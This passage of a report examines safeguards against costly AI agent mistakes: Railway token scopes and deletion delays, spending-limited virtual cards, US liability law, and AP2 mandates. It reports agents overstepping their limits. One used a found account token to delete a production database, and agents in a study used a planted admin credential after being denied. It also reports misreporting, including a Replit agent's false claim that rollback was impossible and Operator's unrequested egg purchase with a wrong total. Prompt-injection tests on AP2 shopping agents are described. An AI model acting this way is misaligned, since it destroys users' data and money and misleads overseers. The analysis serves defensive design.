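When a request arrives, the service looks up its token and checks whether the token covers the requested resource and operation. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that a customer can create and a fourth option, OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access through the browser.

| Token | What it reaches | Could it delete PocketOS's production volume? |
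|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project | Not if issued for staging; probably, if issued for production |
| OAuth | What the user approves on the consent screen | Depends on what the user approved |

The token in the file was an account token. Abdelwahab says the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. According to the current documentation, a user creates an account token by choosing "No workspace" in a menu, and could easily assume that this option grants less access.

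Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed is only partly convincing. The first three tokens differ in which resources they can reach, and Railway doesn't describe a version of them that can change domains but not delete volumes. If the domains belonged to the production service, the narrowest suitable project token would have been a production one, which could probably have deleted the production volume too. A staging project token would have stopped the agent, but it might not have worked for the task PocketOS created its token to do.

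The tokens' names did not help customers choose between them. In an older thread on Railway's forum, a user called pascal assumed that project tokens didn't work with the API, because Railway's command-line tool used a different variable name for them than for "API tokens".

OAuth comes closer to what Crane wanted. In its guidance for agents, Railway explains that the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share and at which of three access levels, from viewer to administrator. Access tokens expire after an hour, so one left in a file soon stops working, although an application can request a longer-lived token that renews them. For agents working in a user's terminal, Railway instead recommends its command-line tool, which saves its login session on the user's machine, where an agent may again be able to read it.

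Giving an agent a token with limited permissions is not enough if it can find one with broader permissions. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested this with small open-weight models working on nine kinds of database. They gave the agents restricted accounts and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents read and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied a request. This was rare overall, but most agents never came across the credential. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20. The behaviour resembles what happened at PocketOS, but the rates don't apply there, because the researchers counted these cases after the fact and tested much weaker models.

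### Why the backups seemed lost

Railway lets customers schedule snapshots of a volume, but Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its snapshots. Crane quotes that warning to explain why PocketOS lost its snapshots along with the database. The newest other copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

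Abdelwahab gives a different reason for the missing snapshots. He says the call triggered a cascading delete, which removes a record and every record that depends on it, and that this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. His wording suggests that the backup data still existed, but he doesn't say so outright. He also says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case a data centre fails.

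On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used, while Kaya and colleagues attribute the recovery to Railway's own backups. Either way, Railway still had data that the agent's call had not erased.

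Kaya and colleagues found the same pattern in two earlier incidents. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of an application that SaaStr's founder was building. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the database. In February 2026, an agent deleted DataTalks.Club's database at Amazon and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from an internal snapshot.

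These well-known cases make recovery look more dependable than it is. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API call and asked whether Railway had a snapshot (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway may have had no usable copy of that volume, or nobody may have looked for one. A customer planning for the worst case should assume that this kind of rescue will recover nothing, because Railway had not promised it.

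### The delay that the API lacked

Railway already used soft deletes, which can be reversed for a set period before the provider erases the data, but only in its dashboard. When a person deleted a volume there, Railway put it in a queue, emailed the customer a link to restore it, and erased the data 48 hours later. The API skipped the queue and deleted volumes immediately.

After the incident, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. A reply to another customer, sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* describes the API change in the same way. The change moved the point of no return from the time of the request to two days later, without Railway having to determine whether a person or an agent had sent the request.

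The delay can confuse callers. In August, alfer-svg (2026) complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that the API reported success but the volume remained in the list. The customer tried the command-line tool and the dashboard, then attached the volume to a throwaway service and tried again. Railway's support bot replied that one of the attempts had worked, that the volume was in its 48-hour delay before deletion, and that nobody could shorten the wait. An agent may also try other methods when a volume is still listed after a reported deletion. That would have been risky in this project, where another volume held live production data.

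### What PocketOS could change and what only Railway could

PocketOS chose the token and left it in a file the agent could read. Moving the token somewhere the agent couldn't read it would have been the more reliable fix, because that works whatever the token's scope and doesn't require the customer to understand Railway's token types.

PocketOS also had no recent backup outside the volume, only a three-month-old copy. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to export the whole database regularly and store the copy offsite, since only such copies survive the deletion of a volume or project. With the nightly exports in the guide's example, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings on 24 April instead of three months. However, the example stores the exports in the same Railway project, where an account token could presumably delete them too. The guide also mentions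 storing them outside Railway, which is safer as long as the key to that storage isn't stored in the same set of files as the token.

There is some evidence that ordinary backups are enough if the mistake can't reach them. Kaya and colleagues used a script to run a fixed list of destructive mistakes on four relational databases, and the minimum backups described in the vendors' documentation restored every tracked row that was lost.

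Only Railway, not PocketOS, could make the API wait before deleting, create a domain-only token, or move Railway's snapshots to a different disk. Railway's Guardrails feature lets workspace administrators disable certain actions for other members, but when Abdelwahab wrote his post, its only two policies concerned public network access, not deletion. He also argues that an agent can't go rogue through Railway's own MCP server because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. But PocketOS's agent didn't use that server, and limiting the server's tools doesn't restrict what a token can do outside it.

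Crane wanted Railway to require confirmation for destructive requests. One of his suggestions was to require typing the volume's name, but an agent that can look up the name could still confirm the request. A code sent to the owner's phone would stop the agent unless it can also read the phone's messages. Requiring that code would have kept PocketOS online that weekend, whereas under Railway's delay the service still goes down until someone restores the volume. However, the delay lets automated clean-up scripts keep working without a person present.

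### Where 48 hours help

The new delay would probably have helped PocketOS a great deal. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost the whole window to restore the volume.

A less important volume is a harder case. If an agent deletes an archive at 3 p.m. on a Friday, Railway erases it at 3 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. Railway's email may warn the owner, but the agent's own report may not. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, in at least 20% of the trials where the agent caused damage, it left no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

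The recovery window also depends on how the data is lost. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. They were told on Railway's forum that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that there is "no path forward" for a wiped one. In September, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that every core table in a live database was empty. The volume itself had not been deleted, so the recovery window never started, and the customer had not turned on backups. Railway's bot said it couldn't restore data lost this way.

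Restricting the agent's permissions may not prevent this kind of loss either. Kaya and colleagues gave agents accounts that followed the vendors' advice on least privilege, meaning only the access the work needs. These accounts generally couldn't drop a whole table, but on most of the databases they could still delete rows, since ordinary applications have to. On four of the databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, the loss of original rows stayed almost the same. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from agents carrying out deletion instructions hidden in the data.

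To restore overwritten or emptied tables, the customer needs a history of changes. Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives the database's log of changes and can rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks. The customer has to enable it beforehand. Like the 48-hour delay, it doesn't help with customer records that an agent has leaked.

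### Rate limits and idempotency keys

API companies also set rate limits, which cap the number of requests a client can make in a given period. Once a client reaches the limit, the service refuses further requests until the period ends. Railway currently allows 100 requests an hour on its free plan, 1,000 on its Hobby plan and 10,000 on its Pro plan, which also has a limit of 50 requests a second.

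Suppose an agent has to delete old test databases but is working from the wrong list, and someone stops it after one minute. On Railway's Pro plan, it could have sent 3,000 deletions by then. A limit of ten deletions an hour would have stopped it after ten. Railway says that its limits exist to protect the API from spam and misuse, and they are too high to protect a customer's data. A limit designed to protect data would count deletions separately from harmless requests.

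An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. Suppose an agent asks a payment company to refund $40. The company pays, but the connection fails before its confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so it sends the request again, and the customer receives $80. To prevent this, the agent attaches a unique value, the idempotency key, to the first request and reuses it when retrying. The payment company stores the key with its confirmation. When the second request arrives, the company recognises the key and returns the stored confirmation without paying again.

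Railway's retry advice doesn't mention such keys. It permits a client to repeat a write after a network error, when the client may not know whether the first attempt worked, and it warns against assuming that an action will happen only once. Repeating a deletion is usually safe because both requests name the same volume, but repeating a request that creates something may leave two copies. An extra volume can cause bigger problems. antjanlaban's trouble in April began with two volumes attached at the same location, although the post doesn't explain where the extra one came from.

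The key works only if the retry includes the same key. An agent restored from an old checkpoint, like the CrewAI teams described earlier, may generate a new one. The operator can avoid this by having the runtime derive the key from a detail of the task, such as the number of the order to refund, so that a restarted agent uses the same key.

Rate limits and idempotency keys don't check whether an action should happen at all. PocketOS's agent sent one deletion request, which is within any rate limit that allows deletions. An idempotency key would only have kept Railway from carrying out that request twice.

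## Spending-limited virtual cards for agents

The worst-case bound requires something outside the agent to enforce a total budget, and a card issuer can do this for purchases. A virtual card is a payment card that exists only as a number, an expiry date and a security code. An operator can create a card for each agent or each task, with its own limits.

Stripe, a payments company, sells virtual cards for agents under the name Issuing for agents. Its documentation covers every stage of a purchase, including the points where the spending limits stop applying. The limits work fairly well when the agent asks to spend money, but much less well when the shop collects it.

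### A $75 purchase, from card to settlement

Suppose a company's agent has to book a courier for $75. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents* and Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The operator creates a card and sets its limits, for example $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month.
2. The agent enters the card details at the courier's checkout. The courier's request for $75 reaches Stripe through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.
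3. Stripe checks that the operator's balance covers the amount, that the card is active and that the spending controls allow the purchase. If any check fails, Stripe declines the request without asking the operator.
4. If the request passes, Stripe forwards it to a server that the operator runs, which by default has two seconds to approve or decline it.
5. If the server approves, Stripe authorizes the payment and sets aside $75 of the operator's balance. The courier doesn't have the money yet.
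6. The courier captures the payment, which means that it collects the money. The courier chooses when to do this and what amount to submit.
7. The payment settles, usually one or two days after the authorization, and Stripe records the final amount.
8. If something is wrong, the operator can file a dispute. The courier can contest it, and the card network makes the final ruling if neither side gives in.

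The check in step 4 exists only if the operator builds it. If the operator hasn't set up a server for it, Stripe approves any purchase that passes its own checks. If the server doesn't respond in time, Stripe applies the timeout setting the operator chose in advance. If the operator chose approval so that an outage wouldn't block purchases, only Stripe's own checks apply during the outage. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* warns customers not to treat approved payments as a sign that their server works, because a fallback may have approved them.

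Among other issuers, Increase gives the customer's server four seconds to respond (*Real-time decisions*). Bridge doesn't support the check by default because it takes the money for each purchase from a blockchain wallet, and those transactions take too long to submit.

Even four seconds is too short for a person to read and consider a request, so human approval has to come before the agent gets the card. Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, works that way. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill explains that the agent requests a one-time card, the user approves the request in an app, and Link then releases the card details. The agent supplies the context the user sees, so it can leave things out. Eisenach and colleagues noted the same problem with L3M. Stripe also plans to let users decide when an agent may buy without asking.

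In Stripe's example, the request to the operator's server contains the shop's name, business category, city and country, the amount, and any notes that the operator attached to the card. One note, "allowed_merchant", names a supplier but doesn't restrict the card by itself. The operator's server has to compare it with the shop's name and decline the payment if they don't match. The example request doesn't list the items in the basket, so a server that relied on it couldn't tell what the agent was buying.

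An operator can change a card's limits through Stripe's API at any time, and so can an agent that finds an API key with enough permissions. Stripe also offers tools that let an agent create cards, and suggests having agents watch budgets and freeze suspicious cards. A second agent could reasonably do those jobs, but the operator should keep the key away from the shopping agent, for the same reason that PocketOS should have kept its Railway token away from a coding agent.

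### How $75 becomes $92

In another of Stripe's examples, a merchant collects $92 on a $75 authorization. Stripe says such differences can have ordinary causes, such as a restaurant adding a tip or a business processing the wrong amount.

A limit of $80 per purchase would not have prevented this, because it would have allowed the $75 request and would not have applied when the merchant later collected the money. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* states that spending controls, the operator's real-time check and the card's status don't apply at capture, the point of collection, and that captures for approved authorizations always succeed.

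The operator can dispute the extra $17. Stripe's guide for agents gives 110 days to submit a dispute, but Stripe's *Issuing disputes* gives only 65 days on Visa and 80 on Mastercard for disputes about authorization, the reason used in the example. The process typically takes 30 to 90 days, and the operator can't add evidence after submitting. According to Stripe's *Dispute reasons*, the networks also let some kinds of business collect a certain amount more than was authorized, or exclude them from this type of dispute. An operator working out the worst case should count the $17 as lost.

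The operator's last chance to refuse a payment is the two-second check, because freezing the card doesn't stop a payment that Stripe has already approved. Merchants usually capture the payment within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can capture it up to 31 days after the authorization. If an agent books the wrong hotel and the operator freezes the card an hour later, the hotel can still collect the payment three weeks after that. The operator can't dispute the charge until the hotel captures it, so the only remedy before then is to ask the hotel to cancel.

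A hotel that wants to charge more during the stay, for example for room service, may send an additional authorization request, which goes back to the operator's server. A merchant that just captures a larger amount avoids this step.

Merchants can even collect money without any authorization. Card networks call this a force post, and their rules require the issuer to process it. Synctera, which provides card and banking software to other companies, has the same problem as Stripe. It says its spending controls can't decline a force post and that it opens a case for review instead.

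### Ten $90 charges on a card limited to $100

A monthly limit depends on a running total, and Stripe's total can be out of date. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* says the company adds up spending on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds.

Suppose a card has a limit of $100 per month and the agent hasn't spent anything yet. Within a few seconds, the agent places a $90 order in each of ten browser windows. If Stripe's total is still zero when it checks each request, all ten could pass, and the agent would have committed $900. The documentation leaves this possibility open, but no one has reported it happening, and Stripe may have other safeguards that would catch it.

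A delayed total changes the budget in the worst-case bound:

**Approved spending ≤ B + (n − 1) × c**

B is the limit on the total, c is the largest single charge, and n is the largest number of charges that can arrive within one delay. When Stripe approves the last charge, that charge and everything already counted must fit within B. At most n − 1 earlier charges are missing from the count, and each is at most c, so the total is at most B + (n − 1)c. For the ten orders, this bound is $100 + 9 × $90 = $910, slightly more than the $900 the agent could spend. Tips and other amounts added at capture would be extra.

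The operator can close most of this gap by keeping a separate total on its own server. The server has to add each amount to the total before it answers, so that it checks the next request against the new total. A low limit per purchase also helps because it reduces c.

Operators can also keep little money in the account. Stripe deducts each approved amount from the operator's balance and declines purchases that the balance can't cover. It mentions no delay in this check, so a balance of $100 may be a firmer limit than a $100 cap on the card. But all the operator's cards may draw on that balance, and an empty balance doesn't cancel payments that Stripe has already approved.

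Resets of a spending limit can also let an agent spend more than expected. Stripe's guide for agents describes its spending periods as "rolling", but its page on spending controls says date-based periods start at midnight UTC. If the second description is right, an agent using a card with a limit of $500 per day could spend $500 just before midnight UTC and another $500 just after.

An operator with several agents can have them share a budget instead of giving each one a full budget. Stripe lets the operator set a limit for a cardholder that covers all of that cardholder's cards. Stripe also carries a card's limits over to its replacements. At Synctera, spending on the old card doesn't count toward the reissued card's limit.

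### Single-use cards, category limits and merchant locks

Issuers offer several narrower controls, which restrict where or how often the agent can use a card:

| Control | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use card | Further purchases by the agent, or by a thief who copies the number | One purchase from the wrong shop, and force posts |
| Category limit | Purchases from the wrong kind of business | Purchases from any shop in an approved category |
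| Merchant lock | Purchases from any other shop | The wrong purchase from the right shop |

Stripe cancels a single-use card after approving one payment of more than $1. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* explains that a smaller authorization doesn't count unless the merchant captures it, because many shops first test a card with a small amount. In one example, Stripe approves a $15 payment and cancels the card, but a force post then takes another $5, which the customer may have to dispute to get back. A single-use card should also stop nine of the ten $90 orders if the cancellation takes effect immediately, but Stripe doesn't specify whether it does.

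Category limits suit agents with a narrow job. Stripe's example is a travel agent that can pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants. A spending limit for one category doesn't block the others, so an agent whose only limit is $40 per week for fast food can still buy furniture. The default limit of $500 per day doesn't appear to help, because Stripe applies it only to cards on which the operator has set no spending limits. That would leave only Stripe's general ceiling of $10,000 per authorization.

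Merchant locks are more precise, but in May 2026 Stripe's documentation still listed controls by merchant ID as a private preview, for which customers had to request access. Stripe's *Class Card.SpendingControls*, part of the reference for its public code library, listed controls for categories, countries and whether the card is physically present, but none for individual merchants. Stripe had announced the physical-presence control only in April. Hill says the one-time cards in Link can be restricted to a merchant, and Stripe also offers payment tokens limited to one seller. To lock an ordinary Issuing card to one merchant, an operator outside the preview had to check the merchant's name on its own server.

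Other companies already offered cards that could be locked to particular merchants. Checkout.com's *Card controls* (2025) describes limits by merchant identifier, and Airwallex's *Merchant Brand Controls* explains how to restrict a card to a brand such as Uber. Mercury's *Blocking a merchant on your cards* mentions cards locked to a single merchant.

A merchant lock shares a weakness with the approved hostname in the Cowork attack. If the approved merchant is a marketplace that collects payments for thousands of sellers, the agent can buy from any of them.

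### What a money cap cannot judge

All these controls check only the payment, so they miss mistakes that don't affect it. If the operator wants a $60 toner cartridge for one printer and the agent buys a $60 cartridge for another, the amount, the shop and the category are all correct. The card controls would allow the purchase, though the shop may accept a return.

A purchase can also commit a company to paying more than the first charge. Suppose an agent signs a twelve-month contract that costs $10 for the first month and $100 each month after that. A card with a $10 limit will decline the later charges, but the company may still owe the remaining $1,100. Mercury warns its customers that they may owe money for failed charges even after they block a merchant.

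Free trials are a related problem because they may involve no payment at the start. A subscription service can verify a card with a zero-dollar request, which Stripe approves by default if it passes basic security checks. Under Stripe's rules, this request shouldn't use up a single-use card, so the first real charge after the trial could go through as the card's one permitted payment. Stripe also permits recurring charges on expired cards, so the operator can't rely on expiry to prevent the charge. The operator has to cancel the card, and probably the subscription too.

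The harm may also fall on someone else. For example, an agent could spend $12 on a domain name that resembles a bank's and use it to collect customers' passwords. The purchase would fit within a very small budget and any category limit that permits domain names.

### The $31 eggs

An early test of a shopping agent led to a small purchase that nobody had asked for. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 7 February 2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards.

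The agent found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order. It then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card app alert. The agent reported it afterwards, with an incorrect total of $19.68.

OpenAI said the agent was supposed to ask the user before buying anything, and that it had made a mistake. This safeguard was part of OpenAI's own product, and neither Instacart nor the card issuer could have known that Fowler only wanted to compare prices.

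A limit of $20 per purchase would have blocked the order, but a grocery budget of $50 a week would have allowed it. The limit would also have had to be on the card Fowler had saved at Instacart, because the agent could still have used that card if he had given it a separate one with a strict limit. An operator who issues limited cards also has to check which accounts the agent can log in to and what payment methods are saved in them.

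### Getting the money back

Card disputes were not designed for mistaken purchases by agents. According to Stripe, Visa and Mastercard treat a charge as fraudulent only if the cardholder denies taking part in it. Purchases by a friend or family member don't count as fraud. Stripe's dispute pages don't mention AI agents, but a purchase by an agent the cardholder gave the card to seems more like a family member's purchase than a thief's.

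The other grounds for a dispute mostly concern what the merchant did. A "not as described" claim is of little use if the shop delivered what it advertised and the agent chose the wrong item. A dispute over a cancelled order can fail if the merchant proves that the cardholder agreed to a no-refund policy, which an agent may have accepted at checkout without telling anyone. In the worst-case bound, the recoverable share q is therefore often zero for a mistaken purchase by the agent, unless the shop has promised to take returns. Escrow would give the buyer more time to object by holding the money until delivery, whereas an ordinary card payment can settle before the goods arrive.

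### Who bears the loss under US law

US law protects consumers more than the card networks do when someone uses their money without permission, but a user who gives an agent a card has usually given some permission.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E are the main rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), which Lexaris reproduces, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The text of 12 CFR 1005.2(a) published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, a code or another means of access to the account.

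Under the official commentary, if someone exceeds the authority a consumer has given them, the consumer is fully liable for the resulting transfers until the consumer notifies the bank. Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* reproduces an older copy of the commentary, where comment 2(m)-2 uses the example of a family member. By contrast, under 12 CFR 1005.6, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers.

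Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. The law firm considers the dispute between a user and their bank "largely settled". In its view, users who hand over their credentials are responsible for what the agent does, even if they didn't intend it. The exceptions are when the user had already notified the bank or the bank had breached its own security procedures. A user who loses control of an agent should therefore contact the bank as well as the agent's provider.

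Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z (12 CFR 1026.12(b)), a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is generally at most $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. Giving an agent the card probably creates at least apparent authority. Fowler would have had a slightly better argument that the purchase was unauthorised, because he had given the agent a login and asked it only to search. But he received the eggs, and his article doesn't mention an attempt to recover the money.

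Companies have less protection. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Regulation Z protects some business credit cards against unauthorised use, but Stripe's *Fraud liability* says that a business on one of its US platforms qualifies only if it has issued fewer than ten cards under its programme. A company that creates a new card for every agent or every purchase could reach ten within a day. Stripe doesn't say whether cancelled single-use cards count. If they do, a company that uses them to limit the damage from fraud could lose its Regulation Z protection. A platform that issues agent cards to its customers also bears their fraud losses, because Stripe charges the platform for the reimbursements those customers are owed.

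### What remains unsettled

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, considers these rules less clear than Goodwin does. It says that existing consumer protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Its head of policy, Kelvin Chen, warned in American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready* that people could lose all their funds without knowing how to get relief.

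It is uncertain whether a software agent counts as a "person" under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An agent is neither, and Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also argue against applying the law of human agents directly to AI agents, which they regard as software. But this gap doesn't clearly help the consumer. If the agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer. If the company that runs the agent made it, the consumer gave that company the means to do so. If no person other than the consumer made the transfer, it doesn't meet the definition of an unauthorised transfer. A court or regulator could still read the text differently, especially if the consumer had expressly told the agent not to buy anything.

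Attacks are harder to classify. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that a transfer can still be unauthorised if a criminal tricked the consumer into providing access to the account. If an attacker uses a malicious web page to get the card number from an agent and then makes purchases with it, the consumer has a good argument that the same rule applies. If the page instead persuades the agent to buy something from the attacker's shop, the agent is using a card that the consumer gave it willingly. The commentary's rule about tricked consumers leaves unclear what happens when the attacker tricks software instead.

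Consumers might also argue that a mistaken purchase is an "error" under 12 CFR 1005.11, which the bank must investigate. The definition includes "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) raises the concern that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes, particularly when another AI agent handles the order for the seller and no human notices an obvious problem. If the bank transferred exactly the amount the shop requested, it could reasonably reply that the mistake was in the order, not the transfer.

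If the bank doesn't have to pay, the user can try to recover the money from the company that provided the agent. OpenAI admitted that its agent should have asked Fowler before buying the eggs, but whether such an admission entitles a user to compensation from the provider depends on the provider's terms and on areas of law other than Regulation E and Regulation Z. Goodwin sees disputes between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf as the real risk.

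## Signed purchase limits in the Agent Payments Protocol

A card issuer enforces a spending limit without knowing what the user asked the agent to buy, and the shop never sees the limit. Some newer systems attach limits to the purchase so other parties can also check them. Stripe offers a token that specifies a seller, a maximum amount and an expiry. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds mandates, which are signed records of the purchases or payments the user allowed an agent to make.

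### Stripe's Shared Payment Token

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant to buy a $60 lamp. The company that runs the assistant has the user's card on file at Stripe but doesn't want to give the lamp shop the card number. The company can instead create a Shared Payment Token, a limited reference to the stored card. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the company sets the token's seller, maximum amount and expiry. The shop uses the token to charge the card.

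Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* defines the token's maximum as the most that a seller can capture, so a shop with a $60 token should be unable to collect $75. This maximum looks firmer than the limit on a Stripe virtual card, which no longer applies once Stripe has approved a payment. The company can also revoke the token at any time before the shop uses it, which matters most if the company didn't set the API's optional expiry.

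However, the agent's side sets all these limits. According to Stripe, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction total. If the assistant puts a $600 lamp in the cart by mistake, the token will allow $600. The operator can reduce this risk by having ordinary code set the maximum from a price the user has confirmed. But the shop cannot check that the operator did this, because the token carries no evidence of what the user agreed to. In June 2026, Stripe still offered the token only as a private preview.

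### Roles and mandates in AP2

AP2 is meant to supply that evidence. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Work on the specification is continuing at the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
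- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are approving and collects their consent. It could be part of a wallet app or a browser, but a language model may not run it.
- The merchant sells the goods and signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment method.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.

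One company can play several or all five of these roles. Each role's checks must run in deterministic code, even if a language model does the rest of that role's work.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, while a closed mandate covers one specific purchase.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
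| Open form | The items and merchants the user allows | The amounts, payees and payment methods the user allows |
| Closed form | One specific checkout | One specific payment for that checkout |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the checkout, so an attacker who steals a payment mandate for a pair of shoes can't use it to pay for a television.

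### A purchase with the user present

If the user is there to approve the final cart, the agent needs only closed mandates:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent picks a payment method and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the signature on the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
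5. The merchant checks the signature on the checkout mandate, compares the hash with its own checkout and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate and token belong to this checkout. It then processes the payment and issues a signed receipt, and the merchant issues another.

The agent's purchase is limited to the exact cart at the exact price, and the user is the main safeguard, though according to AP2 an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job.

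In step 3, AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with a digital credential that an outside issuer gave the user, or lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after collecting the user's consent. In the second case, a valid signature shows only that the company vouches for that consent. The merchant has to trust the company to show the user the right screen and to keep the signing key away from the agent.

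### A purchase with the user absent

When the user won't be there, they approve two open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. Later, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout as before. The agent then signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them along with the open ones. The other parties divide the checks as follows:

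| Party | Signatures and links it checks | Limits it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The user's signature on the open checkout mandate, the agent's on the closed one, and the hash of the checkout | Items and merchants |
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | The user's signature on the open payment mandate and the agent's on the closed one | Amount, payee, payment method, dates and any total budget |
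| Payment processor | The payment mandates and their links to this checkout | That the payment token covers only this checkout |

In this table, "the user's signature" includes one that the agent's provider made on the user's behalf.

A merchant or credential provider that doesn't recognise a limit must treat that limit as failed, and can then ask for the user to come back and approve the purchase directly.

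This division gives the merchant sole responsibility for checking the items, although the merchant also profits from the sale. A dishonest merchant could accept an item that isn't on the user's list, and the credential provider wouldn't notice, because it receives only the payment mandate. Anyone who later compared the two mandates would see the mismatch.

Further problems arise when the user is away for a long time. AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. But one of the tasks AP2 is meant to handle is buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, which could take weeks. Under AP2, the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates, but the protocol doesn't describe a way to notify merchants or credential providers when a user withdraws one. Stripe, by contrast, can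 itself refuse a revoked token.

### The $119 running shoes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes overnight for up to $120. The price limit is easy to express, but the item limit is harder because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines it as a list of product IDs, with no built-in way to specify a category such as running shoes. The agent therefore picks twelve pairs from a shop's catalogue, and the user approves the list and the price limit before going to bed.

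One of the twelve pairs is poorly made and costs $119, and someone has written its catalogue description to influence AI agents. The agent chooses it over a better pair on the list that costs $90. The merchant confirms that the shoes are on the list, the credential provider confirms that $119 is below the limit and that the payee is allowed, and the processor confirms that the payment matches the checkout. Every signature is valid and the user loses at most $119, but they wanted a good pair of shoes and none of these checks covered quality.

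The user could prevent this by approving only one pair, but then they would have to do the shopping themselves. A developer could also add a new type of limit to AP2, such as a minimum customer rating. Merchants whose software doesn't support the new limit would have to reject the purchase, and the others would probably check it against ratings from their own catalogues, which may be unreliable too.

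The agent can also make the mandate too broad. AP2 doesn't require an open mandate to include an item list, so a mandate that limits only the price and the merchant would let the agent buy anything the merchant sells within the price limit, such as a $119 toaster.

### Prompt-injection tests from January 2026

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested a similar situation with a shopping agent they built on the first version of AP2. The user was present in this design, and the shopping agent, merchant agent, credential provider agent and payment processor agent all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use.

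In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent ranked suitable shoes first. With instructions added to one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's requirements, such as a preferred brand. The other four were less clear because the product partly matched the request.

Ten trials with one model and one request can't give a precise success rate. Even with ten successes out of ten, a 95% confidence interval extends down to about 69%. The study also measured rankings rather than purchases. A user who is present sees the cart before approving it and might notice the wrong brand, but if the user were absent, nobody would look at the cart before the agent paid.

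In a second test, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data from the agent that handled credentials. The agent exposed such data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to retrieve it in three more. Mandates don't prevent this because they limit purchases, and the agent was deciding whose records to open. Version 0.2's rule that all checks must run in deterministic code should prevent it if developers include a check on access to customer records.

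### Using a mandate more than once

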